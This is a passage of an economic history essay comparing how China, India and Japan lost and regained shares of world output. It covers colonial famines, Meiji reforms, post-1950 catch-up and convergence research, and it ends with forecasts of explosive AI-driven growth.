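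In their reply, *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Hickel and Sullivan deny that the north escaped. More than 1.2 million people died in the North-Western Provinces and neighbouring districts in 1877, and the north's death rate rose from 41.2 per thousand in the 1890s to 47.6 in the 1900s. Roy attributes the north's excess deaths to diseases such as malaria, and notes that its population grew from each census to the next between 1871 and 1901. Both accounts could be right, since famine deaths can fall while deaths from disease rise.

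Roy's argument about state capacity is weakest at explaining the government's choices. According to Hickel, it exported record amounts of grain during the famines, and in 1876 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, threatened to imprison people who gave food to the poor. Allowing charity required neither railways nor rainfall statistics. Capacity also depends partly on earlier choices, and Roy himself has criticized the colonial government for spending too little on infrastructure and too much on the army.

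Roy is right that nobody has the data to show whether famines were rarer or less deadly before British rule. Hickel cites an 1880 British commission that praised the Mughal emperors' famine relief. This is good evidence that people knew other policies were possible, but it does little to establish how many lives those policies saved. The most defensible conclusion is that drought started the late nineteenth-century famines, and that bad transport and harsh policy made them much deadlier. Roy and Hickel disagree less about the Bengal famine of 1943. Roy accepts that wartime food procurement caused it, but he blames Bengal's elected ministers for the lack of relief, while Hickel blames Churchill's government.

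China had more famines as well. A series that Sullivan and Hickel cite records one or two great famines a decade in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and six or seven a decade from the 1840s onward. They point out that China grew 190 to 240 kilograms of grain per person in the late nineteenth century, while India later avoided mass famine with about 189 kilograms. They conclude that China had enough food and that people starved because the Qing state granaries had declined, which they blame on the drain of silver to Britain. But a national average can't show whether grain could reach an inland province with no railway. The Taiping war was also exhausting the treasury that funded the granaries.

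In *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s*, the sociologist Rutar (2024) accepts that extreme poverty was far from universal before capitalism but disputes that capitalism made it worse. He dates capitalism from the start of sustained growth in income per person. By this definition only England, and perhaps the Netherlands, was capitalist before 1800, so the fall in European wages during the sixteenth century came too early for capitalism to have caused it. He doesn't deny that colonial rule caused poverty and destruction, and he disagrees with Sullivan and Hickel largely about whether to blame capitalism for it. That disagreement has little bearing on whether Indians and Chinese became poorer.

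### Cheap cloth for buyers and lost income for spinners

Around 1900 the Indian economist Romesh Chunder Dutt argued that trade with Britain had impoverished India by destroying its handicrafts, as Roy recounts in *Adapted Tirthankar Roy interpretation*. But most buyers of British cloth were Indians, and many of them were poor.

Suppose ten farming families each earn 100 rupees a year and spend 10 on cloth. One family earns 30 of its 100 rupees by spinning. Imports then halve the price of cloth and end the demand for hand-spun yarn. The other nine families are each 5 rupees better off. The spinning family saves 5 rupees on cloth but loses 30 in earnings, so it is 25 rupees worse off. Together the ten families gain 20 rupees, so average real income rises.

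If two of the ten families spin, the group loses 10 rupees. If those two then find other work that pays 20 rupees each, the group gains 30, although each of the two is still 5 rupees worse off than before. The result therefore depends on how many people lose work and how soon they find other work. In India, the women who lost their spinning income often had few other ways to earn money, and nobody taxed the buyers of cheap cloth to compensate them. Women who spun only for their own families' clothes fared better, because cheap cloth saved them time without reducing their income.

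Cloth consumption per person roughly doubled between 1820 and 1900, so buyers did gain. Each family's gain was small and spread over decades, while a spinner could lose a large part of her income within a few years.

### Losing share while incomes rise

The European Union's share of world GDP has nearly halved since 1980, from 27 percent to 14, which the Council of Economic Advisers attributes partly to slow growth in Germany and other member countries. Yet Western European income per person rose 84 percent between 1980 and 2016, from 20,950 to 38,511 in 2011 dollars, according to Bolt and van Zanden. Western Europe and the EU don't include exactly the same countries, but the difference is too small to matter here. The gains were uneven, and Italian incomes fell by 4 percent between 2010 and 2016.

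Slower population growth accounts for about three-quarters of the EU's loss of world share after 1980, measured in logarithms, compared with 31 percent of China's loss and 22 percent of India's between 1820 and 1913. The population of the EU's present member countries grew by roughly a tenth after 1980, while the world's grew by more than four-fifths. Europeans stayed rich because their output per person kept growing, nearly as fast as the world average.

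India after independence is a harder test than a rich region at peace. Its share of world output fell from 4.2 percent in 1950 to 3.1 percent in 1973, which implies that its economy grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world's. The average gap between 1820 and 1950, mostly under British rule, was 1.0 points. But Indian income per person rose by half between 1950 and 1980, and life expectancy has climbed from about 36 years in 1950 to almost 70.

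China, by contrast, had the same share of the world economy in 1973 as in 1950, but in 1958–61 it had one of the worst famines in history, when government policy and censorship let tens of millions of people die.

Whether a loss of share brought hardship depended mostly on domestic conditions: whether output per person was growing, whether the country was at peace, whether the government got food and medicine to people in bad years, and whether people who lost their work could find more. Falling behind made these conditions worse mainly when it let a stronger power interfere, as Britain did when it set Indian taxes and famine policy and when it sent a fleet up the Yangzi.

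## How Meiji Japan escaped subordination

Foreign powers also used warships to push Japan into unequal treaties, about a decade after China signed its first. By 1911 Japan had ended the last of the treaties' restrictions and had defeated both China and Russia in war. By Maddison's estimates, its share of world output hardly changed over that period.

| Japan | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
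| Share of world output | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Income per person, relative to the world average | 100% | 84% | 91% | 91% |
| Total output, relative to China's | 9% | 13% | 30% | 66% |

Between 1820 and 1870, Japan's output, much like India's, grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly than the rest of the world's. After 1870 it grew by 2.4 percent a year, about 0.3 points faster than output elsewhere. If Japan had kept falling behind at its earlier rate, its share of world output would have been about 1.5 percent in 1950. Japan gained mainly on its neighbours, because China's economy grew so little.

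Even in 1913, the average Japanese person was poorer than the world average. Japan's total output was 14 percent of America's, below the usual range for a great power in Lind's figures. Its share of world output was higher in 1950 than in 1913, but by then it had lost the Second World War and was under foreign occupation. Its share is therefore almost no guide to when Japan was powerful.

### From the unequal treaties to a national tax

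The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who had governed since 1603, controlled only about 15 percent of Japan directly. Some 260 lords ruled the rest, each with his own army, taxes and laws (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng 2017, *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*). Japan had no national treasury or army in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry brought an American squadron into Edo Bay and demanded that the country open its ports.

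Perry obtained a first treaty in 1854, and in 1858 the shogunate signed trade treaties with the United States and four European powers. The 1858 treaties exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and took away Japan's right to set its own tariffs. From 1866, Japan could charge a tariff of only about 5 percent on most imports.

Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, resisted by force. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and British, French, Dutch and American ships attacked Choshu in 1864. Both domains then bought Western weapons. In 1868 they and two allies overthrew the shogunate and formed a government in the name of Emperor Meiji, who reigned until 1912.

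The leaders of this Meiji Restoration had called for expelling foreigners, but once in power they copied them. In 1871 they abolished the domains, and in 1873 they reformed the land tax. Lords had taken part of each year's harvest, but landowners now paid 3 percent of their land's assessed value, whatever the harvest. Real government spending tripled between 1871 and 1874.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) calculate in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that by 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China. Japan spent 11 percent of its budget on education in 1880. Spending as much per person would have used up nearly all of the Qing government's revenue.

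The government introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the military monopoly of the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors. Farmers revolted against conscription, school and the land tax, with as many as 100,000 taking part in some revolts. A rumour spread that the new telegraph lines carried Japanese blood to foreigners, who drank it. The government put down the revolts and often executed the leaders, but in 1877 it cut the land tax to 2.5 percent. That year its conscript army defeated a samurai rebellion in Satsuma.

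### Foreign teachers, state factories and silk

Elementary school became compulsory in 1872. By 1879, 58 percent of boys and 23 percent of girls attended. In 1880, after more protests from farmers who needed their children's labour, the government reduced the compulsory period from eight years to three.

The government also hired about 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers, for an average of four years. In 1876 they accounted for about 2 percent of government spending. Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer, ran the Imperial College of Engineering, where students learned in English and spent long periods working in mines and companies. In 1871 the Iwakura Mission took about a hundred officials and students abroad for two years to study Western society and technology.

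The state built or took over shipyards, mines and textile mills. It opened a model silk mill at Tomioka in 1872 with French machinery, and women who trained there later taught its methods elsewhere. Most of these enterprises lost money. During the 1880s the government sold many of them to private firms, often cheaply, but it kept its arsenals.

Japan paid for much of its imported machinery with raw silk, its largest export until the 1930s. The timing was lucky, because a silkworm disease had ruined much of the French and Italian crop when Japan opened its ports. Farm families could raise silkworms with little imported equipment, so silk earned foreign currency before Japan had much modern industry.

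Japan's cotton mills developed under the 5 percent limit on tariffs. A lack of tariff protection therefore can't fully explain why Indian industry fell behind, though Japan's government helped its manufacturers in many other ways.

### Technical books in Japanese

For fifteen years after the Restoration, the reforms did little to change what Japan sold abroad. Manufactures stayed at about a quarter of exports or less until 1883. Their share then roughly tripled, reaching about 60 percent by 1896. Juhász and colleagues think the main reason for the rise is that Japanese entrepreneurs could by then read about modern production in their own language.

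Researchers searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, and someone who could read only Arabic had 71 to choose from. An adviser to the lord of Satsuma could read Dutch but not English, so he had to wait a year for a Dutch translation of an English book on cotton spinning.

Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery, and translators working separately might have invented different ones. A government institute therefore produced an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". At least 74 percent of the technical translators Juhász and colleagues could identify for 1870–1885 worked for the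 government. The national library's collection of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

To test whether this mattered, they estimated how much each industry could learn from British technology. They compared the words in English-language manuals for the industry with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere, and treated each list as a vector:

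similarity = (patent vector · manual vector) ÷ (length of patent vector × length of manual vector)

A score of 0 means the texts share no vocabulary, and 1 means they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while lead, tea and spices scored about 0.01 or less. The scores don't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, which matters because translators may have favoured industries that were already promising.

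Between the early 1880s and just before 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster, on average, and their productivity 1.2 points faster. In the other 36 regions taken together, exports from high-scoring industries grew more slowly than other exports, though these industries did better where people spoke one of the four languages rich in technical books. High-scoring industries had also lagged in Japan between 1875 and 1880. The relationship there turned positive around 1890, was statistically clear by 1895, and doesn't depend on textiles alone.

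This is good evidence that the industries with the most to learn from Britain led Japan's export growth, but weaker evidence that books caused that growth. Other changes came at about the same time. The engineering college produced its first graduates in 1879, the government began selling its factories, and Japan's first large, profitable cotton mill opened in Osaka in 1883. Publishers may also have printed more manuals because factories wanted them. Even in the basic test, the score accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth among 71 Japanese industries.

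Books and training probably worked together. The economist Serguey Braguinsky found that Japanese cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive and more profitable in the 1890s. Those engineers had learned from both technical manuals and foreign teachers.

### The victories of 1895 and 1905

Japan began to recover its legal autonomy before it had won a major foreign war. In July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in Japan from 1899, and the other powers later did the same. By 1894 Japan had a constitution, a parliament and a court system on European lines. It regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

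About two weeks after the British agreement, Japan declared war on China over control of Korea. China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than any Japanese ship, but the Japanese fleet was faster and had more quick-firing guns. It won the main naval battle, and the Japanese army captured the Chinese fleet's last base in February 1895.

Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95 with a much smaller economy. Judging from Maddison's figures for 1870 and 1913, Japan's output was about a fifth of China's at the time, and its strength on Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, was only about two-fifths of China's. China ceded Taiwan and paid Japan an indemnity worth about four times what the Japanese government had spent in the year before the war.

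Even after its victory, Japan was not yet an equal of the European powers. Within days of the peace treaty, Russia, France and Germany pressed Japan to return the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria, and it gave way. Three years later Russia took a lease on the peninsula's main harbour, Port Arthur.

Japan spent much of the indemnity on armaments, allied with Britain in 1902, and attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904. Russia had about three times Japan's output, but it had to supply its army over thousands of kilometres of mostly single-track railway. Japan fought close to home and borrowed heavily in London and New York. In May 1905 its fleet, whose battleships were all built in Britain, destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic. By then Japan was running short of money and trained men, and the peace treaty gave it no indemnity.

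Japan's share of world output rose by only a third of a percentage point between 1870 and 1913, so a growing share can't explain these victories. Japanese heavy industry explains little of the first one, since foreign shipyards were willing to sell Japan the warships it couldn't build, including its most important ones. Japan had an effective state well before it had an industrial economy. By 1895 the land tax and the conscript army were more than twenty years old, while manufactured exports had been rising for only about ten years.

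### China's Self-Strengthening Movement

China bought similar weapons but did not escape subordination. In the Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861–95, Qing officials built arsenals and shipyards, founded naval academies and translated Western technical works. They also started mines, telegraph lines, and steamship and textile companies. Koyama and colleagues argue that the movement nevertheless stayed largely confined to military technology. China had no equivalent of Japan's land reform, compulsory schooling or national railway programme.

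Provincial governors ran many of the projects and had to fund them locally. The fleets were also largely regional. When the French destroyed the Fuzhou fleet in 1884, the northern fleet gave it almost no help, and the southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war with Japan ten years later.

China's leaders were more divided over reform than Japan's. Conservative officials attacked reformers as traitors, and local people often opposed new technology. In 1877, amid unrest, the authorities tore up China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line near Shanghai. Japan's government faced similar hostility but usually overcame it by force.

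Koyama and colleagues explain the contrast by the size of the two countries. In their model, a ruler's power weakens with distance from its base, and the cost of that power rises with the square of its strength. When enemies threaten from both ends, one central government can defend a small territory at lower cost than two can. In a large territory, two governments cost less because each defends the nearer frontier, but they leave the interior weakly governed and hard to reform.

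Japan had good reason to unite, while China was under pressure to give more power to its provinces. China faced Russia by land and the Western navies by sea, and in 1874 its leading statesmen argued over which frontier to defend first.

The model shows how the same threat could unite one country and weaken another. Koyama and colleagues chose the values in its numerical example for clarity, however, so the example is not evidence that size mattered this much. They suggest that Korea and Vietnam were too small to hold out, but Siam had fewer people than either and stayed independent, helped by its position between British and French colonies.

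Defeat by Japan changed Chinese politics more than earlier defeats had. Ma and Rubin (2024) argue in *Ideology and economic change* that the imperial ideology could not account for a Japanese victory, and that the shock led China to borrow from the Meiji reforms. The Qing court announced such reforms in the early 1900s, but the provincial assemblies it created as part of them helped bring down the dynasty in 1912.

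### What one success can prove

Japan had some advantages in 1868 that its small share of world output doesn't reflect. Maddison puts its income per person in 1870 about 40 percent above China's. In 1800 about 12 percent of Japanese people lived in towns of more than 10,000, compared with under 4 percent in China. One estimate is that Japanese income per person grew by 0.26 percent a year between 1721 and 1874, though the economic historian Yuzuru Kumon sees no direct evidence for the growth in crafts and services underlying it.

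Some historians also credit high literacy under the Tokugawa. Juhász and colleagues reply that the mix of exports stayed much the same for twenty-five years after the trade treaties of 1858, which would be odd if literacy had been enough, though it may still have been necessary. Their strongest literacy figures come from army recruits in 1909. In all but one of the 47 prefectures, more than 90 percent of recruits could write a formal letter. Those men went to school in the 1890s, so the figures can't show how many people could read a technical manual in 1883.

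A tradition of central government was not enough either, because China had a much longer one than Japan. In *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, the economic historian Debin Ma describes Japan's fragmentation before 1868 as crucial. The domains of Satsuma and Choshu could buy weapons and secretly send students to Britain without the shogun's permission. More recently, Ma, Rubin and Yin, in *On the Origins of Modern East Asia*, treat political centralization and the acquisition of knowledge as joint causes of Japan's success. The two ideas are compatible if independent domains helped bring in new methods and a central government then spread them.

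Luck also helped Japan. China attracted more foreign pressure because it was closer to Europe and had a larger market, and civil war occupied the United States from 1861 to 1865. Western merchants could trade with Japan under the treaties, so their governments had little reason to pay for a conquest. Japan's leaders had also seen China lose the First Opium War and had time to learn from it. A determined invasion in the 1850s would have been harder to resist because Japan's forces were divided into some 260 separate armies.

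The tax and army reforms probably did most to free Japan from foreign control, because they came early enough to affect the war of 1894–95. Schooling and translation probably mattered more for the industrial growth that followed. But Japan was the one success among many poor countries, so almost anything distinctive about it could explain the outcome. Juhász and Steinwender find in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* that nineteenth-century governments tried many different policies to promote industry, and that evidence on their effects is still limited.

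Comparing 71 Japanese industries gives better evidence than comparing Japan with China, but it can't show that another country with the same technical books would have succeeded. China had over 30,000 technical books in Chinese by the early 1960s, but its growth did not pick up until after 1976. Japan's record shows that a country so far behind in the 1860s was not bound to lose its independence, but it is little help in judging how good the other countries' chances were.

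### Japan's rule over its neighbours

Japan soon treated its neighbours as the Western powers had treated it. In 1876 it used gunboats to obtain a treaty that exempted Japanese residents of Korea from Korean courts, while Western residents of Japan were still exempt from Japanese courts. It took Taiwan in 1895, made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910, a year before Japan regained control of its own tariffs.

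Japan's escape from subordination contributed to China's losses. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and its full-scale invasion, which began in 1937, was a major reason China was poorer in 1950 than in 1820.

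## How Asia regained its share after 1950

By 2008, the last year in Maddison's estimates, China's share of world output was back to about its 1870 level. India's share had more than doubled from its low point in 1973.

| Share of world output (percent, Maddison) | 1950 | 1973 | 1989 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| India | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Japan | 3.0 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
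| United States | 27.3 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| Western Europe | 26.2 | 25.6 | 22.4 | 17.1 |

For later years, *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026) uses data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The paper is part of a series from the council that advises India's prime minister on economics. It puts China at 19.6 percent of world output in 2025, the United States at 14.6 percent and India at 8.2 percent.

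These figures can't be joined to Maddison's. The IMF data put China's share at 4.0 percent in 1992, whereas Maddison put it at 7.7 percent in 1989, and China certainly didn't lose almost half its share in three years. The series differ because the IMF uses price surveys from 2017 to 2021, while Maddison used estimates for 1990 and also reduced China's official growth rates, which he thought were too high.

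### A faster rise than fall

By Maddison's estimates, China's economy grew 4.2 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's between 1973 and 2008. That was more than twice the 1.8 points a year by which it had lagged during its decline from 1820 to 1950. China's share of world output took 80 years to fall from 17 percent to under 5, and 35 years to recover. India's economy grew 2.3 points a year faster than the rest of the world's from 1973 to 2008, after growing about 1.0 point a year more slowly during the decline.

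One reason Asia regained its share faster than it lost it is that a country far behind can install in a few years what took the leaders decades to develop. China's output hardly changed between 1820 and 1950, so its share of world output could fall only about as fast as the rest of the world grew. That growth was limited because the leading economies had to invent most of what made them grow.

That advantage shrinks as the country catches up. The IMF shares imply these gaps with the rest of the world:

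| Growth gap (points a year) | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2000 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| 2000–2010 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 2010–2020 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 2020–2025 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 2025–2030 (IMF projection) | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The pandemic exaggerates the change after 2020 because China's economy grew that year while India's shrank. From 2010 to 2025, the gaps were 3.4 points for China and 3.1 for India. But if the IMF's projection is right, China has already made most of its gain in share.

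China's income per person, relative to the world average, has recovered more fully than its share of world output. Maddison estimates that it was 90 percent of the average in 1820, and Sanyal and colleagues put it at 18 percent in 1992 and 112 percent in 2025. China now produces a fifth of world output, down from a third in 1820, because its share of the world's population has fallen from about 37 percent to 17 percent.

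India's income per person was also 18 percent of the world average in 1992, and it had reached 45 percent by 2025. Maddison's figures put it at 80 percent in 1820 and 44 percent in 1913. The two series don't match closely enough for a precise comparison, but India's relative income has probably recovered only to its early twentieth-century level, still well below that of 1820.

### Japan and South Korea

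Japan recovered first. Its growth gap between 1950 and 1973 was 4.3 points a year, almost the same as China's over the following 35 years. It already had engineers, factories and a government used to promoting industry, and its firms bought foreign technology on a large scale. For example, the company that became Sony obtained a licence from the American firm Western Electric to make transistors in the early 1950s.

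Japan's share of world output then fell from 8.2 percent in 1992 to 3.3 percent in 2025, according to IMF data, and its income per person fell from 3.5 times the world average to 2.2 times. Its share is now close to Maddison's figure for 1820, when Japanese income per person was about the world average.

South Korea, a Japanese colony until 1945, was much poorer than Japan in 1950. In the 1960s it exported clothing, plywood and wigs, which needed a lot of labour but little capital. The government controlled the banks and gave cheap loans to firms that met export targets. Exports earned the foreign currency to buy machinery, and the country moved on to steel, ships and electronics. Its first large steelworks opened in 1973 with Japanese money and technical help.

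South Korea was among the ten fastest-growing countries in each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, according to *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?* (Johnson and Papageorgiou, 2018). By 2025 its income per person was 2.5 times the world average and higher than Japan's.

Low wages helped poor countries enter export manufacturing, but they can't be the whole explanation, since they had helped Asian cotton mills much less in 1910 than one might expect. After 1950, workers in the successful exporting countries were healthier and better schooled. Their governments could also set tariffs, exchange rates and industrial policies, which colonial India and treaty-port China could not.

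### Why China outpaced India

China and India had similar incomes per person around 1980, and China's government had been free of foreign control for about as long as India's. According to Johnson and Papageorgiou, China was one of the ten slowest-growing countries in the 1960s and the fastest-growing in both the 1990s and the 2000s.

Mehrotra (2026), in *Why the Dragon and the Elephant Diverged*, traces much of the difference to health and schooling before the reforms began:

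| Around 1980 | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 66 | 54 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 45 | 110 |
| Literacy | 65% | 44% |
| Children per woman | 2.7 | 4.8 |

China's growth began on farms. Between 1978 and 1984 the government broke up the communes and gave households long-term rights to use the land. Farmers had to deliver a quota to the state, which paid more for it than before, but they could sell the rest. Farm output grew by 7 to 8 percent a year, and rural incomes doubled in the first half of the 1980s. In India, farm output has not grown by more than 3.2 percent a year in any decade since 1950.

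Higher farm productivity freed workers for other jobs, and rising incomes created demand for simple manufactured goods. China's townships and villages set up factories that employed many of the people leaving farming. From the early 1980s, local governments could keep much of the revenue they raised, so a new factory brought in money for roads and schools as well as wages. Officials' promotions also depended partly on local growth. Indian local governments had fewer powers and less money, and most rural work outside farming remained informal and unproductive.

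China also invested far more. In 1992 it saved at about 1.7 times the world average rate, while India saved at roughly the average. By 2025 China's rate was still about 1.6 times the average, and India's had risen to about 1.3 times. These ratios divide each country's share of world saving by its share of world output. They are approximate because the underlying figures in Sanyal and colleagues apply saving rates at market prices to PPP output. The extra investment raised output because China still had so many better techniques to adopt.

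India kept strict controls on private investment and imports until a shortage of foreign currency in 1991 pushed the government into reform. But its share had already risen from 3.1 percent in 1973 to 3.9 percent in 1989, so the 1991 reforms can't have started the recovery. Much of India's later export success came from software and other services, which employed educated people in cities but few of the people leaving farms.

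Mehrotra also thinks the form of colonial rule hurt India. He argues that China kept its own administration under foreign pressure, while India inherited one that Britain had designed to collect revenue. This may have mattered, but South Korea and Taiwan were full colonies of Japan and both grew far faster than India after independence. The evidence that health, farming and rural industry mattered is more direct, though a comparison of two countries can't show how much each contributed.

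### Whether poor countries usually catch up

Four Asian successes don't make a rule. Economists test for one by asking whether poorer countries generally grow faster per person than richer ones, which they call convergence. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, take every country's income per person in a given year and compare it with the country's growth over the next ten years:

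growth per person = constant + β × log of starting income

If β is negative, poorer countries grew faster on average. Each country counts once, so China and India have no more weight than Togo and Paraguay.

Richer countries pulled further ahead at 0.5 percent a year in the decade from 1985, but poorer countries caught up at 0.7 percent a year in the decade from 2005. At the later rate, a country with an eighth of the income of the richest countries would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than they do and take a century to reach just over a third of their income.

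China grew much faster than this rule predicts. In 1992 its income per person was about one twenty-second of America's, which implies a growth advantage of roughly 2 percentage points a year. Over the next 33 years its actual advantage was about 6 points, and India's was more than 3. Recent convergence is therefore a poor reason to expect other countries to repeat China's recovery.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, also find that poorer countries have been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s. They attribute most of the change to faster growth in developing countries. Kremer and colleagues give more weight to a slowdown in the richest quarter of countries, which grew fastest in the 1980s and has grown slowest since 2000. A Center for Global Development reply to Johnson and Papageorgiou supports convergence with a count of countries instead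 of a regression. Of the 43 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65 percent have since grown faster than the high-income average.

Johnson and Papageorgiou concluded that developing countries as a group had not closed the income gap with rich countries over the past half century. Output per person in low-income countries shrank in the 1980s and 1990s, then grew by 2.4 percent a year in the 2000s, compared with 1.7 percent in rich countries. But oil and metal prices rose sharply in that decade, and growth slowed in many poor commodity exporters once prices fell. Low-income countries with wars or very weak governments grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the others.

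Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. If growth is measured from 1960, the losses of the 1980s cancel out much of the later progress, whereas a moving ten-year window shows the change after 1990. Kremer and colleagues answer the point about commodities by removing resource-rich countries, and the trend remains. They can't show that it will last, and they say it could be a blip after centuries of divergence. Johnson said there had been "signs of a little catch-up" that might not continue, the American Economic Association reported.

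These studies also cannot show which policies produce a recovery. Kremer and colleagues found that many of the policies and institutions that predicted growth in the 1980s no longer did so by the 2000s. Countries with higher scores for political rights, for instance, grew noticeably faster than others in the decade after 1985 but at almost the same rate in the decade after 2005.

More recent figures suggest that many poorer countries are not catching up. Sanyal and colleagues cover the 35 economies that each produced at least half a percent of world output in 1992. Apart from China, ten of them had incomes at or below the world average in 2010. By 2025, India, Indonesia and Colombia had gained on the world average, Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria had fallen further behind it, and the other four had barely moved. Growth in China and India raises that average, which makes it a demanding benchmark,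 and the ten did somewhat better against the United States. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* adds that the long fall in extreme poverty has stopped, mainly because the countries where it persists have grown too little. This is a sign of trouble in the poorest countries, but it doesn't measure whether they are catching up with richer ones.

### China's share could fall again

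Countries that gain share can also lose it later. *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026), a study from the World Inequality Lab in Paris, projects that China's share of world output will level off and then decline in the second half of this century. India would overtake China around 2060, and by 2100 India would have 16 percent of world output, China 7 percent and the United States about 5 percent.

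This is a scenario for a programme of global redistribution that Chancel and colleagues advocate, and it assumes that average incomes become equal in every country by 2100. Each country's share of output then equals its share of population, so the figures for 2100 follow from the assumption. The path looks doubtful well before then, because it has China's economy reaching twice the size of America's by 2035. China's economy was 1.34 times as large in 2025, and the IMF expects it to be about 1.47 times as large in 2030. China would then need to outgrow the United States by about 6 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2035.

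The population forecast behind the scenario is more reliable. China's share of world population falls from 17 percent to about 7 percent by 2100, partly because so few children have been born there in recent decades. To keep a fifth of world output with 7 percent of the population, China would need an average income nearly three times the world average, which is possible, since America's is 3.4 times the average today. In an alternative scenario where large income differences between countries persist, China's share of output still falls to 12 percent. Its people could be much richer than they are now and still produce a smaller share of the world's output.

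### Independence before recovery

China and India regained control of their affairs while their shares of world output were near their lowest. China recovered the right to set its tariffs around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their special courts there in 1943. India became independent in 1947. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, when it produced less than 5 percent of world output. Growth in their shares can't explain these changes, which owe much more to nationalist movements and the effects of two world wars on the colonial powers.

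Their shares were no higher in 1973 than in 1950, so independence alone was not enough to restore them. The shares recovered when governments that could set their own policy also had a healthy and increasingly literate workforce, invested heavily, and made better use of foreign techniques.

Asia's recovery also depended on the leading economies. The United States opened its market to its Cold War allies Japan and South Korea, and gave Chinese goods normal tariff treatment from 1980. Western firms sold machines and licences, and later built factories in China. If the leaders had withheld their technology and closed their markets, all four countries could still have grown, but probably much more slowly. The same would be true if automated factories had removed the advantage of low wages.

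The fourth premise, that recovery was slow and depended on copying, is therefore right about copying but only partly right about speed. China's recovery was faster than its decline, but it began very late. China's share first fell to 17 percent around 1870 and did not return to that level until about 2008. In between, the country went through foreign invasion, civil war and famine. India's share fell below 8 percent shortly before the First World War and, if the IMF's figures are a fair guide, has only recently risen above that level again.

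## Share loss when growth gaps reach tens of percent a year

China's decline between 1820 and 1950 and its recovery after 1973 both happened at average growth gaps of less than 5 percentage points a year. Some researchers think AI could open gaps several times as wide, which would shorten the two historical declines in proportion:

| Growth gap (log points a year) | Years for China's fall (33% to 4.6% of world output) | Years for India's fall (16% to 4.2%) |
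|---|---|---|
| Actual average (1.8 for China, 1.1 for India) | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 46 | 29 |
| 10 | 23 | 15 |
| 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 30 | 8 | 5 |

Correcting India's 1950 figure for Partition would shorten its times by about a tenth.

At high growth rates, subtracting one percentage from another overstates the gap, so the rates first need converting to log points:

growth in log points = 100 × ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

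Growth of 30 percent a year is 26.2 log points and growth of 2 percent is 2.0, so the gap is about 24 log points, not the 28 you get by subtracting the percentages. At that gap, China's fall in world share would take 9.6 years.

This assumes that the entire rest of the world grows at 30 percent. If instead one leader with a quarter of world output grows at 30 percent and everyone else grows at 2 percent, an economy that starts with a third of world output takes about 13 years to fall to a 4.6 percent share, because at first most of the world is growing no faster than it is.

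### Where forecasts of 18, 30 or 45 percent come from

The case for such growth rates is mostly theoretical. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year. His main argument is that AI could restart a feedback loop that sped up growth for most of history. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of employees and researchers, extra output could buy more AI systems, which would raise output again.

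Davidson adds that growth has risen tenfold before. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and he also considers stagnation highly plausible.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once AI can replace most labour. In one of their models, computing hardware that does one worker's job costs about 15,000 dollars, based on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least a fifth of its output. After reviewing nine counterarguments, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against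 placing much confidence in that estimate.

The Council of Economic Advisers' figure of 45 percent a year comes from a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson. Erdil and Besiroglu say that growth in the same model jumps from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent. The rate after the jump is close to the rate at which Hanson assumed computing capacity would improve, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

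Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh arrived at a lower figure of 18 percent for a fully automated economy. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, shows how their assumptions produce it:

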